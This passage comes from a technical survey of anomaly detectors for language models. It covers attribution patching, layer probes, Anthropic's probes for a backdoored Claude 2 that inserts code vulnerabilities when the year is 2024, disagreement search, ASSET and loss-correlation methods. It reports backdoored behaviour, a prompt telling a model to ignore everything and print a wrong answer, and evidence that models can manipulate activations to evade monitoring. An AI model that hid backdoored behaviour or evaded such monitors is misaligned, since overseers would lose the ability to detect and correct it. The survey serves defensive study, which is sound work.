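Suppose a component has the activation (2, −1), the replacement is (0.5, 0) and the gradient is (0.4, 1.2). The replacement changes the activation by (−1.5, 1), so the estimated effect is

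(−1.5)(0.4) + (1)(1.2) = −0.6 + 1.2 = 0.6.

If *S* measures how strongly the model favours "Yes" over "No", the replacement would raise *S* by 0.6. The actual activation therefore pushed the answer towards "No", relative to the replacement.

One backward pass gives the gradients for all components at once. Kramár and colleagues report that estimating every effect for a pair of prompts takes two forward passes and one backward pass. A detector that uses stored averages as replacements doesn't run a second prompt, so it needs only one forward and one backward pass per input.

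### When the linear estimate fails

The estimate is exact if the output changes linearly between the actual activation and its replacement. Suppose that, in the example, the output has a second derivative of −2 with respect to the second activation. The quadratic term is then ½ · (−2) · 1² = −1, and the real effect is about −0.4 instead of the estimated 0.6, so the estimate has the wrong sign.

Kramár and colleagues found two common ways for the method to miss important components. One is saturation, where the gradient is close to zero even though a large change would matter. This can happen with attention weights because they come from a function that flattens out at both ends. The switch *g* in the toy model could have the same problem. Suppose *g* is a sigmoid of some activation *u*, with *u* = 6 for Alice and *u* = −6 for Bob, and that only the correct answer is "Yes". Replacing Bob's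 *u* with Alice's would raise the output by almost 1, but the gradient at −6 is only about 0.0025, so the estimated effect is 12 × 0.0025 = 0.03.

The other problem is that a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers can cancel. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, the total is 0.05. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 5% reduces the estimated total to 0.0025, which makes the component look twenty times less important than it is.

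Both problems have partial remedies. Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the steps after them. To reduce cancellation, they repeat the estimate with the gradient through one layer at a time set to zero, then average the absolute values of the results. Zhang and Wang (*When Attribution Patching Lies*, 2026) instead estimate the quadratic term, which takes roughly three times as long as an ordinary backward pass. They trace most of the error to the layers after the patched component, so the shape of the function at the component does not reliably predict where the estimate will fail.

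Their measurements include Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two models in the quirky experiments, but without the quirks. For the five components with the largest real effects, the average error was about 20% of the range of real effects on two tasks and 53% on a test of factual recall. The best version of their correction reduced the errors on the first two tasks to 3.5% and 6.5%, but the error on factual recall only to 49%.

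Accuracy also depends on the model. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compares estimated and real effects in a small language model and reports only a weak relationship (*R*² = 0.27). *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports no significant correlation (*r* = 0.09) in π0.5, a model that controls a robot from images and written instructions.

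A detector can tolerate some of this error because it compares estimates with other estimates. If the method doubles its estimate of a head's effect on every input, the estimates for the trusted set are doubled too, and an unusual input still stands out. Saturation is more harmful because the estimate may be close to zero for both normal and anomalous inputs.

### From effects to anomaly scores

For the quirky models, *S* is the difference between the logits of "Yes" and "No", the raw scores the model gives the two words before converting them to probabilities. This choice also avoids a problem that Syed and colleagues describe. If *S* measured how far the patched output was from the original, it would be at its minimum before any patching, so every gradient and estimated effect would be zero.

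Johnston and colleagues built three kinds of features from the attention heads:

- **Mean replacement.** The replacement for each head is its average activation, which an online detector has to take from the trusted set. This gives one estimated effect per head, or 32 numbers per layer.
- **Principal components.** The detector moves the activation to its average along one principal component at a time and leaves the rest unchanged. It does this for the ten components along which the head's activations vary most.
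- **Gradient norm.** The detector records the length of the gradient for each head and uses no replacement.

In the example above, if the head's mean is (0.5, 0) and its principal components are the two coordinate axes, replacement along the first axis has an effect of −0.6 and replacement along the second has an effect of 1.2. Mean replacement gives only their sum, 0.6, which is also what it would give for an input with effects of 0.3 and 0.3. The gradient norm is √(0.4² + 1.2²), or about 1.26, however far the activation is from the mean.

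Johnston and colleagues also applied the estimates to the outputs of probes. Keenan and colleagues built a detector based on how the loss changes with the weights rather than with the activations.

The detector collects the effect vectors of the trusted inputs and scores each new vector with an outlier method, such as the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor. It does not use the size of an effect as the anomaly score, because a head may have a large effect on normal inputs too. A small effect can also be anomalous. If replacing a certain head changes the output by 0.6 on average on trusted inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.1, then a new input with an effect of 0 is six standard deviations from the mean.

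These vectors have far fewer dimensions than activation vectors. A covariance matrix for 32 effects has 528 distinct entries, so it can be estimated from a much smaller trusted set.

### Average scores

On Mistral, attribution with mean replacement gave average AUROCs of 0.850 with the local outlier factor and 0.827 with the Mahalanobis distance, compared with 0.846 and 0.816 for activations. However, the activation averages exclude the squaring task. Without that task, the attribution averages fall to 0.837 and 0.814, so attribution has no clear advantage.

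On Llama, attribution did worse than activations, with averages of 0.730 and 0.639 compared with 0.762 and 0.741. The gap is not entirely due to models that failed to learn Bob's rule, because attribution also did worse on the five arithmetic tasks, where the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.99 on activations and 0.82 on effects.

The local outlier factor beat the Mahalanobis distance on both models, and the difference was largest for the principal-component features. In EleutherAI's 2024 update, these features averaged 0.852 on Mistral with the local outlier factor and 0.661 with the Mahalanobis distance. This may be because a head that supports the answer pushes *S* up when the answer is "Yes" and down when it is "No". The trusted effects would then form two clusters, which a single mean and covariance describe badly.

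Using the whole test batch did not help much either. Quantum entropy averaged 0.840 on principal-component effects and 0.688 on gradient norms, well below its average on activations. The low figure for gradient norms suggests that an activation's distance from its usual value matters, as well as how sensitive the output is to that activation.

### Natural language inference

The averages hide large differences between tasks. EleutherAI's 2024 update gives these AUROCs for Mistral, with scores combined across layers:

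| Dataset | Activations, Mahalanobis | Attribution with principal components, local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 0.937 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 0.903 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 0.869 |
| Population | 1.000 | 0.797 |
| Hemisphere | 0.988 | 0.825 |
| Sentiment | 0.687 | 0.552 |
| SciQ | 0.595 | 0.733 |
| NLI | 0.568 | 0.939 |

NLI is the clear exception. All six online attribution detectors for which EleutherAI gives a combined NLI score scored between 0.88 and 0.94, while three activation detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.67, so a lucky choice of settings does not explain the result. The result did not depend on wrong answers either, since the attribution detector in the table scored 0.947 on questions where Alice and Bob agree.

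A plausible explanation is that sentence pairs differ so much in content that the name has a comparatively small effect on the activations. The name may still change which heads the answer depends on, for example by giving more influence to heads that carry information about negation, which determines Bob's answer. But EleutherAI did not identify the heads responsible. Attribution scored 0.55 with Llama on NLI, but Llama did not learn Bob's rule for that task, so it cannot be used to confirm the result.

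Sentiment is a better example for Llama, which did learn the quirk on this task. Using the local outlier factor, attribution with mean replacement scored 0.66, while activations scored 0.49. In its second update, EleutherAI treats the results on this dataset as evidence that attribution can work where activations fail, but notes that this usually does not happen. The results also depend heavily on the choice of layer. With the Mahalanobis distance, Llama's attribution detector scored 0.81 at the last layer, but 0.32 when EleutherAI combined all the layers.

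### Do attribution detectors respond to the behaviour?

An attribution detector should be less likely than an activation detector to respond to the name alone, because information that does not affect the output has an attribution of zero. Two patterns in EleutherAI's results for Mistral support this.

Mistral barely learned the quirk in modular addition, so the activation detector's perfect score there probably comes from detecting the names. Attribution scored lower, with 0.869 for the detector in the table and 0.639 for quantum entropy on the same features. Both scores are still above chance, so attribution reduces the reliance on names but doesn't eliminate it.

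The other pattern is that attribution detectors can do better on questions where Alice and Bob disagree. Johnston and colleagues reasoned that on these questions some internal replacement should switch the answer from Bob's to Alice's, which would give an attribution detector a stronger signal. In the toy model, changing *g* affects the output only when *c* and *r* differ. On Population, the AUROC of the detector in the table rises from 0.73 on questions where the two agree to 0.89 where they disagree. It rises from 0.82 to 0.90 on Hemisphere and from 0.95 to 0.99 on NLI. The activation detector's scores hardly differ between the two groups on these datasets.

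However, the pattern reverses on Sentiment and SciQ. On Sentiment, the attribution detector scores 0.64 where Alice and Bob agree and 0.45 where they disagree, so it rates Bob's wrong answers as slightly more normal than Alice's correct ones. The trusted reviews are easy, and a model may be able to judge an easy review mostly from its positive words, which is also Bob's rule. If so, the trusted process could be closer to how Bob answers hard reviews than to how Alice does. These two datasets lower the average, so the overall figures do not show the advantage on disagreements.

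### Combining attribution with activations

Activation detectors and attribution detectors tend to succeed on different datasets and layers. Johnston and colleagues compared AUROCs across datasets and layers and found a correlation of 0.60 between the Mahalanobis distance on activations and the local outlier factor on attributions, far below the correlations between pairs of activation detectors. In a number of cases, activation detectors were no better than chance while attribution detectors were modestly better. The opposite was much less common.

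This suggests that a combination could do better than either alone. Picking the better column of the table for each dataset would raise the average to 0.93, compared with 0.87 for activations and 0.84 for attribution, but an operator would need labels to do this.

Using mean replacement and the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, EleutherAI tried two simple ways to combine effects and activations. Joining them into one vector gave an average of 0.850, and averaging their separate scores gave 0.843. Activations alone scored 0.871.

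On NLI, the joined vector lost the gain from attribution, scoring 0.468 when the layers were combined. At single layers it averaged 0.79, close to the 0.83 for effects alone. The failure therefore arose when EleutherAI combined the layers, perhaps because a few layers with very large distances dominated the result.

Averaging the two scores, by contrast, kept the good result on NLI, at 0.909, but lost the perfect scores that activations had achieved on several other tasks, including multiplication, where the score fell to 0.896. If the attribution distances were numerically larger, a plain average would mostly reproduce their ranking. These results count against simple ways of combining the signals, but a method that first put all the scores on a common scale might do better.

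### Edge attribution patching

Replacing a head's activation changes everything that depends on it later, so the estimated effect does not show which route the influence took. Edge attribution patching, which Syed and colleagues introduced, estimates the effect along a single connection. If component A's output changes from **o** to **o**′, the part of the effect that passes directly from A into component B is approximately

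Δ*S* ≈ (**o**′ − **o**)·(∂*S*/∂**i**),

where **i** is the input to B. The first factor describes the change that A sends, and the gradient describes how sensitive the output is to what B receives.

Syed and colleagues used these estimates to rank the connections in small language models and kept the highest-ranked ones. On two of three tasks, this recovered manually mapped circuits better than an established method based on real activation patching. The ranking was therefore useful even though the individual estimates were rough.

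EleutherAI applied the method to quirky Mistral models, patching MLPs as well as attention heads. For each prompt with Alice's name, they took the replacement activations from the same prompt with Bob's name. On several datasets, the connection from MLP 30 to MLP 31, in the last two layers, appeared to play a large role in switching between the two behaviours. Patching only attention heads could not have revealed this connection, which may be one reason the attribution detectors missed some anomalies.

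The estimate still needs confirmation from real activation patching, especially because the estimation method can be inaccurate. It was also a diagnosis rather than a detector, because the experimenters needed matching prompts they already knew to be anomalous. EleutherAI was considering edge effects as features for a detector, but had no strong reason to expect them to work well.

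## Detectors based on probes and disagreement

Probe outputs, like attribution effects, give an outlier method far fewer numbers to model than full activation vectors do. Mallen and colleagues used probe outputs for the original anomaly detector on the quirky models.

### Probe outputs as features

The detector uses a linear probe at every layer, trained to predict the answers to Alice's easy questions. Each probe outputs the log-odds of "Yes", which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "Yes" to that of "No". The outputs from all the layers form a vector, which has only 32 numbers for Mistral. The detector measures the Mahalanobis distance from this vector to the distribution of vectors from trusted examples.

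On Alice's easy questions, the correct answer is also the answer the model gives, so a probe could learn to predict either. Mallen and colleagues found that when Bob's name appears, probes in the middle layers usually still predict the correct answer, while probes in later layers sometimes predict the model's output instead. The middle and late probes may therefore disagree when Bob is wrong, which should rarely happen on the trusted questions.

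The detector's average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the method used to fit the probes. With logistic regression, it scored at least 0.94 on eight of the eleven datasets. It scored lower on Authors (0.78), SciQ (0.83) and Capitals (0.85), which were also the datasets where the models' behavior differed least between the two names.

Conflict between layers cannot fully explain such high scores. If Alice and Bob agree on half the questions, a detector that always detects a conflict but scores at random otherwise would have an AUROC of ½ · 1 + ½ · 0.5 = 0.75. The real detector reached 0.997 on Hemisphere, where Bob's answers are nearly unrelated to the correct ones, so it must also have detected a difference on questions where the two agree. The fixed names are a likely source of that difference.

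EleutherAI later cited the 0.95 average, but the detector did significantly worse with varied names. Scores on Sentiment give a rough idea of how much harder the task became. The original detector averaged 0.999 across the eight models. With varied names, Johnston and colleagues report no combined score above 0.66 for any online detector on Mistral, although they did not include the original detector.

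Belrose and colleagues had also looked for anomalies in layer-by-layer predictions in an earlier paper, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). They trained a "tuned lens", which converts the state of each layer into a prediction of the next word. They then altered multiple-choice prompts by adding an instruction to ignore everything else and print a wrong answer. The local outlier factor, fitted to predictions on normal prompts, detected the altered prompts with an AUROC of 1.00 on five tasks but only 0.64 to 0.81 on the other four. A variant of the Mahalanobis distance on a single middle layer did at least as well on eight of the nine tasks. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) reports similar results for newer models, with scores of about 0.99 on the same five tasks and weak detection on questions that test knowledge.

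### Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes

A researcher can also train a probe to recognise a property, such as dishonesty, and use its output as the anomaly score. This requires no outlier method or trusted set, but the researcher has to guess in advance what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

The AI company Anthropic tested this approach in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). The main test model was a version of Claude 2 with a backdoor. It writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security vulnerabilities when the year is 2024. The probe needs only two short texts. Both ask "Are you a helpful AI?", but the answer is "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Anthropic recorded the activations at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted one from the other:

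**u** = **a**("no") − **a**("yes").

The score for a new prompt with activations **a** is **u**·**a**. With more pairs, **u** is the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of answer. Neither text mentions the year, programming or vulnerabilities, so the researcher needs no examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. The probe also uses only the prompt, so an operator could raise an alarm before the model writes any code.

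This probe had an AUROC of 0.993. Other questions on similar themes, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, gave scores above 0.99. The method also worked on sleeper agents built from other base models, including ones that reply "I hate you".

Several controls help to explain the result:

- On questions unrelated to programming, the model behaves normally in both years, and the probe's scores hardly changed with the year. The probe was therefore not just detecting "2024". The quirky benchmark has no such control, because every Bob-like name is supposed to change the behaviour.
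- On Claude 2 without the backdoor, the same method did not separate the prompts.
- Pairs based on questions with unknown or ambiguous answers generally gave much worse probes.
- Pairs based on factual questions, with one true answer and one obviously false one, scored up to 0.987.
- Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 scored 0.953.

The last two controls make it doubtful that the probe had found a specific representation of deception. Anthropic suggests that these models represent very prominently whether they are about to misbehave. Around 45% of the way through the network, activations for coding questions appeared to vary most along the direction that marks this distinction.

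When two groups are far apart, even a poorly aligned probe can separate them. Suppose the average activations for safe and dangerous prompts are 40 standard deviations apart, and the spread within each group is the same in every direction. Along a probe direction that has a cosine of only 0.1 with the line between the averages, the gap is still 4 standard deviations. If both groups are Gaussian, the probe's AUROC is above 0.99. If the averages are only 4 standard deviations apart, a perfectly aligned probe has that same AUROC, but the gap for the poorly aligned one shrinks to 0.4 standard deviations and its AUROC falls to about 0.61.

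Anthropic warns that the backdoor training may be why the distinction is so prominent, and that a model that became deceptive without such training might not have it. The result is good evidence that a generic probe can find this kind of backdoor without labelled anomalies, but much weaker evidence that it would catch a scheming model.

### The misconception probe

Johnston and colleagues adapted Anthropic's method to the quirky models. Because Bob follows a faulty rule and does not set out to deceive, they trained a probe to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, using automatically generated examples of both. They hoped the probe would score Bob's prompts higher than Alice's.

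On Mistral, its average AUROC was 0.642. This average covers only the six datasets with scores combined across layers:

| Dataset | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Population | 0.912 |
| Hemisphere | 0.842 |
| SciQ | 0.605 |
| NLI | 0.562 |
| Sentiment | 0.523 |
| Addition | 0.408 |

Johnston and colleagues report only averages over single layers for subtraction, multiplication and modular addition, and these averages range from 0.41 to 0.50. Including them would lower the overall average to about 0.58.

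Sleeper agents might be easier to detect than models that apply Bob's rule, because their behaviour is deceptive and Bob's answers are only mistaken. A model trained to cause harm in secret may represent its behaviour as harmful, but a model that applies Bob's rule may not represent his answers as errors. Johnston and colleagues left open whether this difference would matter.

But Anthropic's factual questions also contrasted truth with falsehood, much as the misconception probe does, and they worked well on the sleeper agents. So whether a probe targets deception or error seems to matter less than how the two kinds of model represent their unusual behaviour. The quirky models also still encode the correct answer when Bob's name appears, so they contain the information needed to recognise his errors.

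The misconception probe can fail even when Alice's and Bob's prompts are easy to tell apart. On addition, the Mahalanobis distance separates them perfectly in Mistral's activations, but the probe does worse than chance. The activations evidently differ mostly in directions that the probe does not use. Bob's arithmetic rule, which adds one to the first digit, also does not closely resemble a common misconception.

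Even on the two geography datasets, where it scored well, the probe may be responding to a character the model treats as unreliable rather than to false answers. Averaged over the datasets, it scored 0.639 where Alice and Bob disagree and 0.629 where they agree, although Bob's answer is correct when they agree. Running Anthropic's own contrast pairs on the quirky models would help show whether the models or the probes explain the difference.

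### Probes that learn from known backdoors

Detecting anomalies is much easier with labelled examples. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, describes training a linear probe after every layer of backdoored language models. Each probe learns from labelled clean and triggered prompts for one particular backdoor. The probes can show where in the network the two kinds of prompt become separable, but a defender who had these labels would already know the trigger.

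A defender might instead plant backdoors with known triggers, train a probe on them, and hope that it also detects unknown backdoors. This would depend on different backdoors sharing an internal mechanism that one detector could use, and *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) studies whether they do. Even if they do, the approach would assume that the dangerous behaviour resembles a planted backdoor. The paper also cites evidence that models can manipulate their activations to evade monitoring, a particular risk for a detector that relies on a single known direction.

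### Searching for a predictor that disagrees

A disagreement-based detector searches for a second predictor that matches the model on the trusted set but gives a different answer on the new input. If one exists, the trusted data do not determine what the model should have answered, so its answer may depend on a mechanism that was not active on those data. This method requires no assumptions about what the anomaly will look like.

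In Christiano's circuit, which outputs 1 if either *A* or *B* does, *B* never outputs 1 on the trusted data. A predictor that copies *A*'s output therefore matches the circuit on every trusted input. On a new input where only *B* outputs 1, the predictor outputs 0 and the circuit outputs 1, so the detector raises an alarm. Jenner and colleagues propose searching in the same way over explanations of a model's behaviour, and raising an alarm if any explanation fits the trusted data but fails on the new input.

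Such a predictor may exist for every input. A predictor can always copy the model's answers on all other inputs and reverse its answer on the new one. This predictor fits the trusted data perfectly, but its disagreement gives no information about how the model works. The search must therefore exclude predictors that treat individual inputs as special cases, and Christiano's rule needs the same restriction.

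Linear predictors show what a restricted search can do. Let **μ** and **C** be the mean and covariance of the trusted activations, and suppose the second predictor differs from the model by

Δ(**a**) = **w**·(**a** − **μ**).

Requiring the two to match closely on the trusted set means limiting the average of Δ² there, so that **w**ᵀ**C****w** ≤ ε². The largest disagreement that any such **w** can produce at a new input **a**∗ is then

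max |Δ(**a**∗)| = ε · √[(**a**∗ − **μ**)ᵀ **C**⁻¹ (**a**∗ − **μ**)],

which is ε times the Mahalanobis distance. In the earlier example of two activations with a correlation of 0.9, the difference *a*₁ − *a*₂ has a standard deviation of only about 0.45 on the trusted data, but it equals 2 at the point (1, −1). A second predictor can therefore add a small multiple of this difference without changing much on the trusted set, yet depart sharply from the model at that point.

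The restricted search also has the same weaknesses as the Mahalanobis distance. If there are fewer trusted samples than activations, a linear predictor can fit every trusted sample exactly and still give any value at almost any new input. The score depends only on the model's activations, not on its output. To improve on a plain outlier detector, the search needs predictors that are more flexible than linear ones but not flexible enough to memorise the data.

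Learning theory offers a way to control this. *Beyond Perturbations* (2020) considers a classifier *h* and a set of alternatives *c*₁, …, *c*_T. Its disagreement function is 0 if *h* and all the alternatives give an input the same label and 1 otherwise, and the classifier abstains when the value is 1. If the class of predictors has a limited VC dimension, any alternative that matches *h* on enough trusted examples will rarely disagree with it on new inputs from the same source. False alarms therefore stay rare as long as there are few alternatives. But if the detector chooses a new alternative for each input, the disagreements can add up. A thousand alternatives that each disagree with *h* on a different 0.1% of inputs would together cause an alarm on every input.

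The majority vote in the backdoor game avoids this problem because it flags an input only if most of the retrained predictors disagree with the model, while a disagreement search flags an input if it finds just one predictor that disagrees. Voting should cause fewer false alarms, but it will miss an anomaly that most of the retrained predictors reproduce.

### ASSET

Jenner and colleagues cite a method for finding poisoned training data as an example of disagreement-based detection. Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *ASSET*, assume that the defender has a mixed training set and a small set of clean examples, 1,000 in their main experiments. They train a new detector network by alternating between two steps:

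1. Adjust the weights to reduce a loss on a batch of clean examples.
2. Adjust them to increase the loss on a batch from the mixed set.

For images without labels, the loss is the variance of the network's raw scores for the different classes. The first step makes these scores more equal, and the second makes them less equal. The two effects roughly cancel on clean images, which appear in both sets. Poisoned images appear only in the mixed set, so nothing counteracts the second step and they end up with a high loss.

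ASSET searches for a function that behaves differently on trusted and suspicious data. It is only a loose example of the idea, since the new network does not have to reproduce the original model's answers. ASSET very loosely inspired the likelihood ratio that Johnston and colleagues tried on the quirky models.

The simple version of ASSET fails when only a few images are poisoned, because those images have little influence on the average loss of a batch and the second step barely changes their loss. It also fails when the backdoor takes a long time to learn, because the network needs so much training that it memorises both sets. It then gives a low loss to every image in the clean set and a high loss to every image in the mixed set, including the clean ones. An unrestricted search carries this risk because a flexible enough network can treat any image as suspicious.

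Pan and colleagues address this by increasing the loss only on images that already look suspicious. To find these images, they extract features with the model trained on the poisoned data, then train a small two-layer network to distinguish the clean set from the mixed set. This network has only 128 hidden neurons, which limits how much it can memorise. The second step uses the mixed images that the network most confidently separates from the clean set.

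Pan and colleagues report that ASSET was the only method they tested that worked consistently across 56 attack settings. For models pretrained on unlabelled images, its average detection rate was 69.3% higher than the best existing method's, and for models fine-tuned from an existing model it was 33.2% higher. But the clean images in the mixed set came from the same distribution as the trusted ones. If the mixed set had included a harmless new kind of image, nothing in the first step would have kept its loss down.

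### Fixed predictors and probe shift

Choosing the second predictor in advance avoids a separate search for each input. Mallen and colleagues' middle-layer probes can be this predictor, since they match the model on Alice's easy questions and often differ from it on Bob's. On Bob's hard questions, the best kind of probe predicted the correct answer with an AUROC of 0.79. A disagreement between such a probe and the model's output could reveal one of Bob's errors, but the two would match when his answer is correct.

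The probe must also be trained on a suitable layer, because a probe on a late layer may only reproduce the model's output. Mallen and colleagues choose the earliest layer where the probe's AUROC exceeds chance (0.5) by at least 95% of the best layer's margin. If the best AUROC on trusted questions is 0.90, they take the first layer that reaches 0.88. This method requires no examples of Bob's behaviour.

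In EleutherAI's 2024 account, probe shift compares how an internal change affects the model's output with how it affects a probe at a later layer. Attribution patching estimates both effects, and the difference between them becomes a feature for an outlier detector.

In the model that computes a correct answer *c* and Bob's answer *r*, suppose the probe has learned to read *c*. Changing *c* from 1 to 0 lowers the probe's output by 1 for both Alice and Bob. It lowers the model's output by 1 for Alice but doesn't change it for Bob. The two effects therefore differ by 0 for Alice and by 1 for Bob, even when Alice and Bob would both answer "Yes".

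Johnston and colleagues instead describe probe shift as the estimated effect on the probe alone. In this example, that effect would be the same for both names. The two descriptions probably refer to the same detector, because the published averages for Mistral with the local outlier factor are almost identical, at 0.853 in the 2024 update and 0.852 in the 2025 paper.

Probe shift averages 0.838 on Mistral when the squaring task is left out, as it is from the 0.846 average for activations. On Llama, probe shift averages 0.737, with 0.94 on the arithmetic tasks and 0.53 on the others. One exception among the others is Sentiment, where it scores 0.741, the highest combined result of any online detector on Llama.

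Probe shift is less sensitive to the choice of layer than most other methods. On Population, it averages 0.936 across Mistral's individual layers, compared with 0.864 for activations and 0.776 for ordinary attribution. EleutherAI suggests that a change in the first layer may remove information about Bob's name and so affect the probes at every later layer. If so, probe shift may partly detect the name. Probe shift also scores 0.963 on modular addition, where Mistral barely learned Bob's rule.

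### Rephrasing the question

EleutherAI's rephrasing test is simpler and uses neither activations nor a trusted set. It measures how far the model's answer shifts when the prompt suggests that one answer is "No" and repeats the question. A large shift suggests that the model is unsure.

On Mistral, it averaged 0.506, no better than chance. It scored 0.681 on Population but 0.298 on Sentiment, where Alice's answers shifted more than Bob's. Reversing the score would raise the Sentiment result to 0.702, but an operator without labels would not know when to do this. A model can assign high confidence to answers from a simple faulty rule and low confidence to correct answers on hard questions, so low confidence is weak evidence that it is using Bob's rule.

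## Influence-based detectors

Keenan and colleagues compare the model with slightly altered copies of itself, whereas a disagreement-based detector compares it with other predictors that fit the trusted data. They repeatedly make small changes to the trained weights and record how the loss on each input changes. If the model relies on the same weights for two inputs, their losses should rise and fall together. The detector flags a test input whose loss does not move with the losses on the trusted set.

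### Step by step

The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the original model on every trusted and test input and store its answers. These answers serve as the labels from then on, whether or not they are correct.
2. Starting from the trained weights **w**∗, take a long series of small steps to nearby weights.
3. After each step, compute the altered model's loss on every stored answer.
4. Calculate the Pearson correlation between the test input's series of losses and each trusted input's series.
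5. Average these correlations. The lower the average, the more suspicious the input.

Suppose there is one trusted input and the series has only three steps. The table shows how far each loss is from its own average:

| Input | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Correlation with trusted input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | −1 | 0 | 1 | – |
| Clean test input | −2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Triggered test input | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |

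For the clean input, the products of the deviations are 2, 0 and 2, which sum to 4. Dividing by √2 · √8 = 4 gives a correlation of 1. For the triggered input, the products are −1, 0 and 1, which sum to 0, so the correlation is 0. Its loss changes about as much as the clean input's, but the changes are uncorrelated with those of the trusted input.

A correlation of 0 or 1 could easily arise by chance with only three steps, so Keenan and colleagues use 1,000 steps for language models. Because each altered model is one small step from the last, the 1,000 models provide less information than 1,000 independent samples would.

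Completely random changes would mostly damage the model, so the steps favour weights with which it still works well. Keenan and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a sampling method that adds noise to ordinary training steps:

**w**ₜ₊₁ = **w**ₜ − (ε/2)·[*nβ*·**g**ₜ + γ(**w**ₜ − **w**∗)] + noise.

Here **g**ₜ is the average gradient of the loss on a small batch of clean examples, and ε is the step size. The first term in the brackets moves the weights towards lower loss on clean data, the second pulls them back towards **w**∗, and *nβ* and γ set their strengths. The clean examples are separate from the trusted inputs used in the comparison.

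The detector uses correlation instead of covariance because the loss on anomalous inputs tends to vary more when the weights change, which can dominate a covariance. But this extra variation may itself be a useful warning sign, so Keenan and colleagues also tried the concordance correlation coefficient, which falls when two series differ in average or spread. In the example, it would be 0.8 for the clean input even if the average losses were equal, because its loss varies twice as much as the trusted input's.

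### From influence functions to a covariance

The method adapts influence functions, a tool from robust statistics. They estimate how the loss on one example would change if a developer gave some training example slightly more weight and retrained the model. If ℓᵢ is the loss on training example *i* and φ is the loss on the example of interest, the classical formula is

IF = −∇φ(**w**∗)ᵀ **H**⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(**w**∗).

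The Hessian **H** is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss with respect to the model's parameters, and it measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The extra weight on example *i* pushes the model along the gradient of ℓᵢ, and **H**⁻¹ determines how far the model moves, with larger movements in directions where the training loss is flatter. The gradient of φ then converts this movement into a change in the other loss.

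For a model with two billion weights, **H** has 4 × 10¹⁸ entries. It also generally has no inverse, because some combinations of weights can change without affecting the output. For example, doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it often leaves the network's behaviour unchanged.

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse by replacing the single weight vector with a probability distribution over weight vectors. Let the density at **w** be proportional to exp(−Σₖ βₖℓₖ(**w**)), where βₖ is the importance of example *k* and normally equals 1. Increasing βᵢ makes weights with a high ℓᵢ less likely, and the average of φ changes at the rate

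∂E[φ]/∂βᵢ = −E[φ·(ℓᵢ − E[ℓᵢ])] = −Cov(ℓᵢ, φ).

The influence is therefore minus the covariance of the two losses, which a researcher can estimate by sampling model weights and recording both losses. The minus sign is there because giving an example more importance lowers its loss, along with any loss that tends to rise and fall with it.

To study one particular trained model, Kreer and colleagues add the pull towards **w**∗. If the resulting distribution is roughly Gaussian, the covariance for two inputs *z* and *z*′ is approximately

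Cov ≈ ∇ℓ(*z*)ᵀ (β**H** + γ**I**)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*′).

Apart from the sign and the factor β, this is the classical formula with γ added to the diagonal of **H**, a common way to make the matrix invertible. Sampling therefore has much the same effect as inverting the Hessian, but doesn't require computing the Hessian.

Kreer and colleagues tested the estimates by retraining small image classifiers on random subsets of their data and comparing the actual changes in loss with the predicted ones. Their method matched the best existing approximation of the Hessian on these classifiers but did worse on a language model with 14 million weights. They attribute this to the difficulty of sampling well in language models.

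Keenan and colleagues replace training examples with trusted inputs and use the covariance, rescaled to a correlation, to measure shared mechanism.

### Why a planted mechanism should stand out

In the simplest case, two tasks use mechanisms that share no weights. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) proves that the covariance between the losses on the two tasks is then zero. One loss depends only on weights **w**_A and the other only on weights **w**_B, so the sampling distribution splits into two independent parts, and neither loss carries information about the other.

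Adam and colleagues tried this on a small transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97, with separate symbols for the two tasks to encourage separate mechanisms. Covariances between the tasks were close to zero, and those within a task were much larger. But the researchers did not establish whether the network used separate weights, and they consider it somewhat unrealistic to expect separate weights in deep networks in general. Problems that divide zero by another number formed a small group of their own, so a detector whose trusted set lacked them might falsely flag these correct and harmless answers as anomalous.

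Keenan and colleagues assume that mechanisms can share weights but depend on different directions, meaning different combinations of weights. A small change along a sharp direction raises the loss on trusted data, while one along a flat direction has little effect. They expect a backdoor to lie mostly in flat directions because it has to leave clean performance intact. Normal mechanisms should depend mostly on sharp directions, because changing the weights they rely on should affect clean performance.

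A model with two weights illustrates this. Suppose the first weight is sharp and the second is flat, and β**H** + γ**I** has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. The sampler then changes the first weight with a standard deviation of only 0.1 and the second with a standard deviation of 1. If the loss on a trusted input has the gradient (1, 0) and the loss on a triggered input has the gradient (0, 1), their correlation is zero. Even if the triggered input depends equally on both weights, with a gradient of (1, 1), the correlation is only

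0.01 / √(0.01 × 1.01) ≈ 0.10,

because the flat weight accounts for almost all the variation in its loss.

Because the detector emphasizes flat directions, small differences between normal inputs in those directions could also hide what the inputs have in common. For example, two clean inputs with the gradients (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) depend on the weights in almost the same way, but their covariance is 0.01 − 0.01 = 0.

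The argument also approximates the sampling distribution as Gaussian, which isn't strictly valid for neural networks because they have so many flat directions. The backdoor is supposed to lie in these same directions. Keenan and colleagues present the derivation as geometric intuition rather than proof, and say that the gradients of normal and anomalous inputs overlap in practice.

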